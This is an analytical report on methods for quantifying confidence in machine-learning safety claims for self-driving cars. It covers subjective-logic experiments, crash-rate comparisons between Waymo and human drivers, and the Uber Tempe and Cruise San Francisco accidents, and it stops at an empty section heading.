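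If the team's opinion about the 20 test images is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), belief in the detector falls from 0.818 to 0.736, disbelief falls from 0.091 to 0.082, and uncertainty doubles to 0.182. The expected success rate is then 82.7%. A fully trusted test with nine pedestrians would give the same uncertainty.

More tests can lower *u*′, but not below 1 − *b*ₜ. With a trust of 0.9, a million images count for no more than 18 trusted ones, and with a trust of 0.99, for no more than 198. This agrees with the earlier observation that ten times as many pictures of dry nights provide no evidence about rain. The limits of 18 and 198 depend on setting *W* to 2, which is a convention.

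### The traffic-sign experiment

Herd and Burton tried the method on a network that recognises traffic signs. In their scenario, a car drives itself on the motorway and must hand control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a construction sign is dangerous. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

The test set contained 480 images of construction signs. The network recognised 470 and missed ten, so its recall, the share of signs present that it found, was 98%. As an opinion, this result is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Herd and Burton calculate a confidence interval from 95.6% to 99.1% and suggest that a cautious team assume 95.6% instead of 98%.

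They then discount this opinion according to the network's calibration. They measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's stated probabilities and what was in the images. The score was good, at 0.004, but the discount still raises the uncertainty to 0.01, as if the test had included about 200 signs instead of 480, and lowers the cautious estimate to 94%.

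The published intervals are labelled 95% but are wider than 95% intervals should be. For 470 successes and ten failures, the lower bound of a 95% interval is about 96.2%, while 95.6% is the lower bound of a 99% interval. After the calibration discount, the lower bound of the 95% interval is about 95.1%. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, a blog post about the experiment, gives 96% and approximately 95%, which fit the narrower intervals.

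A bigger problem is that the calibration step partly counts the same misses twice. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated network may misclassify more signs and so distort the count. But any construction sign it misclassified is already among the ten misses, and those misses also raise the Brier score.

Finally, they try different values for how much of the specified environment the test images cover. At 99% coverage the lower bound is 91%, and at 90% coverage it is 70%. These values are hypothetical, and the calculation treats 90% coverage as 90% trust in the test. The two differ because the missing 10% might be a harmless kind of cloud or the only conditions in which the network fails.

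Herd and Burton's calculation shows that a single figure for recall hides how low the true recall could be. It gives less support to their conclusion that single figures are too optimistic, because the true recall could also be higher than 98%, and accounting for sample size barely changes the expected value, from 97.9% to 97.7%.

### When 99.5% misses a target of 98%

The effect is larger when a sample is big enough that chance hardly matters. In an example from 2026, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, against a target of 98%. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 99.4%. Allowing for wrong labels and doubtful representativeness lowers the estimate to 98.76% and the bound to below the target.

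One pair of discounts that gives 98.76% is 99.5% trust in the labels and 99% trust in the representativeness of the data. The combined trust is their product, about 98.5%. The 40,000 tests then count as about 131 tests, and the lower bound is roughly 96%. Running another 40,000 tests on the same kind of data would change almost nothing. To raise the bound, the team would have to check labels or collect more representative data.

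The estimate also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, half of the discounted weight counts as failure. If the team thinks a component like this usually works and chooses 0.9, the estimate is 99.4% with the same discounts. The 40,000 tests don't help the team choose between these values.

The size of the discount is often a judgement too. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The sample is large enough that the uncertainty is only 0.0008, so the paper adds more by hand to account for gaps in the developers' knowledge of the dataset's quality.

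Label errors can instead enter the calculation as a measurable probability. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) defines the probability that a random data point has the wrong label, and cautiously assumes that each wrong label hides a dangerous failure. If the component above fails 0.5% of its tests and 0.5% of the labels are wrong, its true failure rate on such data is at most about 1%, ignoring sampling error. Another team can check the label error rate by relabelling a few thousand images, whereas a "trust of 99.5%" would be much harder to check. The paper also rejects the argument that a team may neglect data problems once it has done everything reasonably practicable about them, because the remaining problems may still matter.

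Even a well-founded estimate needs a meaningful target to compare it with. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* that it is often unclear how such metrics relate to safety requirements and how to choose a suitable target value.

### Confidence in a safety contract

A safety contract guarantees an output only while its assumptions hold, so confidence in the contract also depends on what happens when they fail. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, write this as a calculation based on the law of total probability:

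$$P(G) = P(A)\,P(G \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(G \mid \neg A)$$

*A* means that the assumptions hold, and *G* means that the system meets its guarantees. The first term covers a system that works as planned. The second covers its resilience, for example a monitor that detects a faulty camera and switches the function off.

They return to the construction signs, this time with 500 found and ten missed. They have no measurements for the assumptions about the camera and the weather, so they use a standard chart to convert the phrase "very likely true with high confidence" into numbers. They assume that nothing is known about the monitor.

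| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The assumptions hold** | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 91% |
| **Signs are recognised if they hold** | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 98% |
| **The system is safe if they fail** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| **The guarantees are met** | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 98% |

The lower bound for the last row is 89.6%, which Herd and colleagues present as a sign of significant uncertainty despite the high expected value.

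But the expected value of 98% does not follow from the other three. The law of total probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6%. Getting 98% from the belief and uncertainty in the last row requires a base rate of about 0.98 instead of 0.5. Almost all of the uncertainty then counts in the system's favour, including the uncertainty about a monitor that may not exist. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower bound would be about 80%.

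The structure of the argument is still useful because it forces developers to make a separate claim about what happens when their assumptions fail. Here that claim has no evidence, which a reader can see from the third row without calculating anything.

### A separate estimate for each situation

One recall figure for all conditions can hide a weakness in some of them, as with the earlier detector that did well by day and badly at night. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. It then combines these opinions into an overall estimate, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

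When a car's system cannot identify the current situation with certainty, the method can split the evidence among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain and 20% to dry weather, and then fails to detect a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

The researchers first ran a simulation of eight situations with failure rates they had chosen. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates had converged on the true rates, with wider distributions for the rare situations. This checks that the calculation works when its assumptions are true. In the simulation, each situation had a constant failure rate, and the software always had correct information about which situation it was in.

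They then trained YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and evaluated it on 10,000 of them. The results for people varied widely.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All images** | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| **Clear day** | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| **Rainy night** | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
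| **Fog at dawn or dusk** | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a lack of data, which would justify more testing or keeping the system out of such fog. The result also looks like a real weakness, because the 95% interval for 22 people runs from about 10% to 44%, well below the overall 65%. But if many of those people appear together in a few images, they are not independent cases, and the interval should be wider.

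Accounting for the situations also makes the overall estimate more uncertain. Its expected value is still 65.3%, as with the pooled data, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large, as if the test had included roughly 1,150 people instead of 24,650. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the factor is between 15 and 25. The paper describes the larger uncertainty as better calibrated, but it does not compare either uncertainty with results from new drives.

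Assumptions matter more where data are scarce. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3% but leaves the estimate for clear days at 65.0%. The test set had only one case of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, and the method gives an expected recall of 33% for that situation, with an uncertainty of 0.67. The researchers also deliberately assigned some clear-day results to other situations. This made the detector look better in fog than it was, but at realistic error levels it did not change which situations looked riskiest.

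Defining situations more narrowly would show more, but there would soon be too many combinations for the test data to cover. Herd and colleagues also point out that their method counts missing a nearby pedestrian the same as missing a distant one, gives old results as much weight as new ones, and cannot account for situations nobody has thought of.

### Three other ways to calculate confidence

Dempster-Shafer theory, one of the sources of subjective logic, also lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. Herd and Burton describe a version by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, in which assessors rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is, to counter the habit of looking only for support. Dempster's rule then combines the ratings, but it can give strange results when sources conflict. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that rain caused a crash and gives glare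 1%, while another is 99% sure that a software bug caused it and also gives glare 1%. The rule discards everything they disagree on, which leaves glare as the certain cause. Jøsang argues that the rule is meant for combining constraints, where each source firmly excludes some possibilities, and that people apply it to the wrong problems. Subjective logic therefore offers several rules for different situations, and the assessor has to choose the right one.

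A Bayesian network can represent how two pieces of evidence depend on each other. If a claim needs only one of two tests to be sound, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the claim has a 99% chance when the tests are independent but only 90% when both depend on the same dataset. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli (2011) attached such a network to a safety argument. They gave each source of uncertainty a probability distribution over five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, and used these to calculate confidence in the higher claims. They warned that choosing the starting distributions is a problem when an assessor has only subjective judgement.

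In the Baconian approach of John Goodenough and colleagues (2013), confidence is a count of eliminated defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If reviewers raise five defeaters and the developers rule out three, confidence is three out of five. As Herd and Burton stress, this does not mean a 60% probability, so developers cannot combine it with a measured recall. The count is easy to understand and check, but it weights every doubt equally. A team could improve its score from 3/5 to 8/10 by adding five trivial doubts and dismissing them all. In an open context, the score can never honestly reach its maximum because at least one doubt always remains unresolved. Duan and colleagues (2016) later expressed such counts as Beta distributions, which makes them look like test results even though a doubt is not a random trial.

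### The case against calculating

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined the proposed methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually offered as evidence an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past systems. They then searched for and found cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

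Simple invented arguments show how this can happen. Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, with evidence that justifies 99% confidence for nine of them and no evidence for the tenth. A method that averages the ten gives 89%, which looks respectable even though the car may have no defence against one of its hazards. Multiplying avoids this but can give a more careful team a worse score. A case with 100 claims at 99% each comes out at 37%, while a vaguer case for the same car with ten claims at 99% each comes out at 90%.

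Trust discounting can make a detector look better when its test data are poor. In the fog result above, the detector found five of 22 people, and its estimated recall was 25%. If a reviewer decides that the fog images deserve only 50% trust, the estimate rises to 37.5%, because discounting moves it towards the base rate of 50%. The lower bound falls from about 10% to 3%, so a team that looks only at the lower bound will not mistake the discounted result for an improvement.

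Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to judge whether an argument is sound before they calculate its probability. A missing premise is then a reason to repair the argument, even if the evidence for the other premises is strong. A single probability can hide the missing premise, as in the case with ten hazards. Once the argument is sound, a probability can help show how strong the evidence is and where more would be worth gathering.

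### Replies from the other side

Herd and colleagues, in their paper on safety contracts, accept Graydon and Holloway's main point that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it produces. They conclude that developers should identify doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument. They also see their work as compatible with Bloomfield and Rushby's, since dividing the argument into claims with and without the assumptions makes its logic explicit. This is a fair answer to the demand for soundness, but it does not help an assessor decide whether 98% or 93.6% is the right result.

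Without numbers, somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is enough, and she will weigh a doubtful label against a high recall in her head, where nobody can check it. Judging soundness first also has limits in an open context. An assessor who insists on certainty about the test data will reject every case, so to accept any she needs some way of expressing how much doubt she will allow.

A more modest use of the numbers avoids many of the objections. The CUBICS paper proposes statistics for selected components alongside qualitative reasoning for the rest, and describes calculating the safety of a whole car as infeasible. Engineers can see from its table of situations that they should look at fog first, and this would be true with almost any reasonable base rate. A decision to release a car because a lower bound is 98.1% instead of 97.9% depends far more on the details of the method.

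### Whether the numbers have been right

To validate a method for calculating confidence in safety claims, researchers would need many claims whose confidence was calculated before release, and a record of which ones later proved false. Of 200 claims given 99% confidence, about two should prove false. If 20 did, the method would be badly overconfident.

None of the methods described here comes with this kind of validation. Graydon and Holloway complained about the lack of such evidence in 2017, and the later experiments with traffic signs and driving images do not provide it. Herd and Burton write that further empirical work is needed to show how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

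Simulation can test part of this. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) suggests comparing the probabilities that subjective logic infers with known true ones, and checking whether the stated uncertainty matches the size of the errors. The CUBICS simulation makes the first comparison. But researchers know every situation that can occur in a simulation, so simulation cannot show whether a team has set aside enough uncertainty for the situations it left out. A record of real claims could show this, but collecting one would take years because a false claim about a rare failure can look true for a long time.

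## What data from deployed fleets show

Driverless taxis have driven far enough in a few American cities for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Most of the data come from Waymo. Unlike tests on images or in simulators, fleet data include situations that nobody planned. However, the data describe particular streets, and Waymo has since updated its software many times.

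### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo itself publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas.

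| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| **Any reported injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| **Airbag deployment in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| **Airbag deployment in the Waymo car** | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row corresponds to three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any kind, Waymo had about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, and the interval is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if the report doesn't arrive in time. Five additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction in the first row to 86%.

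The precision of a comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends mostly on the smaller sample, which is Waymo's. In an illustration on Waymo's site with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, the confidence interval is almost the same whether the human drivers covered 100 million miles or trillions. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, but this matters less than it seems.

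The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, of which Waymo's cars had 88, compared with 169 expected.

### An independent analysis

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It uses Waymo's published mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, so the independent analysis still relies on company-reported data.

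Crash reports from autonomous vehicle companies and from human drivers are hard to compare. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused damage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They discarded about a quarter, mainly because the incident was not a crash, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. For each of the other 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

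These answers are subjective, but data on police involvement support them. The reports mentioned it in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
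|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| **Side or angle collision** | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| **Hitting the car ahead** | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| **Being hit from behind** | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| **With a pedestrian** | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| **With a cyclist** | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain Waymo's lower overall crash rate. For cyclists, earlier and smaller data left open whether Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's larger dataset now suggests they are much safer, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

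Results for individual cities need similar caution. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure came from only two crashes. By June 2026 its cars had driven 21 million miles there and, by Waymo's own measure, had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The human injury-crash rate for San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in the IIHS comparison by Teoh and colleagues. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates tend to be higher in dense parts of a city. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their figures cover a whole urban region.

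But they also count fewer Waymo crashes, because they exclude crashes a person probably wouldn't have reported. They find 76% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo finds 90% fewer over a longer period. The fivefold difference in the human benchmark therefore has a fairly small effect on the estimated reduction, as long as each study defines Waymo and human crashes similarly. Comparing their Waymo rate with Waymo's human benchmark would give a reduction of 95%, and comparing Waymo's own rate with their human benchmark would give 47%.

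Waymo's overall result is not very sensitive to its correction for unreported injuries. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Differences in roads and times of day are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS analysis happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. But 41% of the Waymo crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, and crash rates tend to be higher late at night. Without human mileage by speed limit and time of day, researchers cannot calculate how these differences affect the comparison.

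The average for human drivers also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Infobae reports the criticism that comparing autonomous cars with this average mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, partly answers this. It compares liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. According to Waymo, its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Compared with all drivers, the reductions were 88% and 92%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

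The insurance study does not isolate sober, attentive drivers. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulations, but nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so there is no corresponding crash rate for real drivers.

### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants to injure. In the IIHS analysis, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of those 31, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

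*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect using federal crash reports from all operators. Someone was injured in 66% of the comparison crashes with human drivers and 28% of the driverless ones. Among driverless crashes with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash.

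Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction in injury crashes. Exposing fewer people is also a benefit, unless empty taxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, the added traffic would cancel the benefit only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

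### Operators that do not publish their mileage

Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and ten involving Zoox vehicles with or without a human supervisor. They could not calculate a crash rate for either company because American companies must report crashes but not miles driven.

Jang avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

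The rear-end result is fairly reliable because it uses coded data from the reports, whereas the language model assigned the right crash type in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. But a company's mix of crash types would stay the same if its crash rate doubled for every type. Waymo accounts for about 79% of the driverless crashes, so the results provide little evidence about smaller operators. All these comparisons use American data, so they provide no evidence about the safety of driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

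### Deaths, freeways and snow

Human drivers in the IIHS analysis were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, that rate would produce 1.1 fatal crashes, and Waymo had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Over 271 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Its total for crashes with serious injuries or deaths is three, so at most three were fatal, apart from any cases still awaiting a police report. At the human rate, three or fewer fatal crashes would occur about 15% of the time. The total distance is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing a death rate no higher than the human one, but their figure applies only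 if there are no deaths.

The large reduction in serious injuries suggests that deaths will also be less common, but the reduction applies only where the cars have driven. The five areas have hardly any snow, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway result. Analysts also caution, according to Quartz (2026), that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A low crash rate on those roads is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a freeway in a snowstorm.

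### Which miles still count after an update

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. If the latest version is worse than the earlier ones, the combined rate will not show this for a while.

Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million in the following quarter. At their usual rates, they would have about 34 injury crashes and 0.6 serious ones over that distance. If an update doubled both rates, the rise to 67 injury crashes would be obvious, but the fleet would still have a one-in-three chance of having no serious crash that quarter. A flaw that causes only rare, severe crashes could therefore persist through several software versions without showing in the totals.

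Waymo defends combining data from different versions by noting that research on emergency braking often groups systems from several manufacturers. To judge whether a particular release is safe, it relies on tests before release and a safety case. Fleet data then serve as a check on the whole approval process. This use is reasonable because a long series of approved versions with good records is evidence that the process works. That evidence is weaker when a release differs greatly from its predecessors, for example because it uses new sensors.

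Insurers face the same problem when they set a premium for a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses credibility weighting, a standard actuarial method that averages a customer's own record with a more general figure. For illustration, suppose an insurer gives Waymo's record in other cities a weight of 80% and the human benchmark 20%. The expected injury-crash rate is 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 3.77, or about 1.3 per million miles, which is about twice the rate in Waymo's record. Justifying the 80% is the hard part, because the right weight depends on how similar the new city's streets are to those where Waymo built its record.

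### The inner and outer loops

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd describe assurance as two connected loops. In the inner loop, engineers collect data, then train, evaluate and improve a model. They also analyse which of its weaknesses could violate a safety requirement, and use the findings to add requirements, select new data or change the design. They repeat this until they have enough evidence for a safety argument. If a review finds gaps in the argument, they repeat the process. Otherwise, they release the system.

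The outer loop begins when the operator learns something from the system in use. An observation that confirms an assumption reduces doubt and may justify relaxing a restriction, once the developers have reassessed the safety case. If an observation contradicts an assumption, doubt increases and the operator may have to restrict or withdraw the system.

Suppose a safety case assumes, based on a small survey, that at most one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out within the car's stopping distance. In the first six months after release, the cars pass a million pedestrians, and 300 of them step out within that distance, or 0.3 in 1,000. The team now has good evidence for the assumption on these streets and may be able to extend the service into the evening.

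In the evenings, the cars pass a football stadium. On match days, 40 of the 8,000 pedestrians there (five in 1,000) step out too close to the cars. Nobody is hurt, but the safety case's assumption about how often pedestrians do this is false for these streets. The operator keeps the cars away from the stadium on match days until the team has revised the safety case.

If the crowds have always behaved this way, the risk was there from the first evening and the team has only now discovered it. If the stadium has just opened, the risk has increased because the environment is changing, and the team should check its other assumptions too. The logs may look the same in both cases.

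### Safety performance indicators

An operator cannot monitor every assumption by reading logs. A safety performance indicator is a measurement linked to a specific claim in the safety case, with a threshold at which the claim comes into doubt. Burton and McDermid ask which indicators regulators could use to decide when a company must take corrective action.

Serious crashes are too rare to serve as the only safety indicator. Waymo's cars have one about every 90 million miles, or about one every five months at the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported in an earlier update. An operator also needs to track more frequent events that are connected with the risk of a serious crash.

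In an invented example, a safety case claims that the cars brake hard for a late-detected object at most once per 100,000 kilometres. A fleet that drives a million kilometres a week should then average no more than ten such events a week. If the operator investigates whenever there are 18 or more in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about one week in 70. If the true rate doubles to 20 a week, there is a 70% chance that the count will reach 18 in the first week.

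A lower threshold of 14 events would reveal the problem sooner but cause a false alarm about one week in seven. Like other near-miss data, the indicator also omits encounters with pedestrians the car never detects, because the car does not brake for them. Operators therefore also need indicators that do not depend on the car's perception, such as public complaints or human review of randomly chosen video.

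Crash totals also miss problems that stop the cars without injuring anyone. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) mentions that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its cars could not handle floods. In the data to June 2026, Atlanta still had 87% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no confirmed serious ones. Phil Koopman, quoted in Infobae, similarly says that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and traffic jams.

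### Widening the operating area in steps

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It started with few driverless miles in each city. In San Francisco, its cars drove 70,000 miles without a driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

Pedestrians bear some of the risk while the company is still gathering evidence that its cars are safe, and unlike passengers, they did not agree to take part. This is a serious objection to learning from operation, because bystanders may be the first people to encounter an overlooked hazard.

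The usual reply is that small stages limit the harm from a mistake. At ten times the IIHS injury-crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's cars would have had about one injury crash in San Francisco over the 70,000 miles they drove in 2022, and about 170 over the distance they drove in 2024. A short first stage can therefore reveal a very dangerous car while limiting the harm, but not a car that is slightly worse than human drivers or one that rarely crashes but often kills when it does.

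Waymo adds that delay also causes harm, citing a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. But the model assumes that the cars are already better than human drivers, which nobody knows at the start of a first stage. Jonathan Adkins, in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

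Gradual release protects bystanders only if the operator stops when the evidence turns bad, and if outsiders can check that it has. For most companies, outsiders can't check because the mileage data are missing. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the regulator require every operator to report its miles by month, place and type of operation, which would let outsiders calculate a crash rate for each new city from the first months of service.

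## What accident and recall reports show

Outsiders depend on accident investigations and recall filings to learn why cars crash, because crash rates do not show causes. In a recall filing, a company describes a safety defect and its remedy to the regulator. For driverless taxis, a recall usually means a software update that the company installs itself. Outsiders can also use these documents to test the common defence that nobody could have known about the condition behind an accident.

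Developers may have failed to foresee the condition that led to an accident, foreseen it but judged it rare, or foreseen it and handled it badly. The best evidence of which happened dates from before the accident, because almost any cause looks obvious afterwards.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

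| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| **5.2 to 2.7** | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| **2.6 to 2.5** | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| **1.5** | Other | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around her |
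| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software suppresses braking for one second |
| **0.2** | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's movement history, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

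Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from nearly 45 mph. Radar detected the woman at 107 metres, but she was about 22 metres away when the software recognised an emergency. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still treated her as travelling along the next lane.

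Uber also designed the software not to brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. The company worried about false alarms and relied on the operator instead. It had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking too, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement.

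Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met such pedestrians, and its training course used motorised dummies to simulate them.

The other failed assumption was that the operator would watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. During that period, in the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew from two people to one. Uber therefore had evidence against a claim that the safety of its tests depended on.

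After the accident, Uber made the software keep each object's history, removed the braking delay and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is a weak test because Uber made the changes in response to this accident. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

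### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses the accident using a report that Cruise commissioned from a law firm.

The taxi dragged the woman while carrying out a safety measure. After a collision, it was supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, such as standing at the roadside out of traffic. This makes sense after a scrape with another car, but the software had not detected the woman under the taxi, so the manoeuvre made her injuries worse.

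Few engineers would think to list a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car as a hazard, and the first impact may have been hard to avoid. But anyone a car hits may end up underneath it, where sensors have a poor view, so the danger of dragging her did not depend on how she got there. Without foreseeing this sequence of events, engineers could have written a rule that the taxi must stay where it is after a collision until somebody checks, which would have prevented the dragging.

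Cruise also handled the evidence badly. The contractors who assisted its cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this information. The commissioned report blames poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. These criticisms are fairly credible because Cruise paid for the report.

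California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In November the company recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Cruise never resumed driverless service, so it is unknown how well the remedy would have worked there.

### Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

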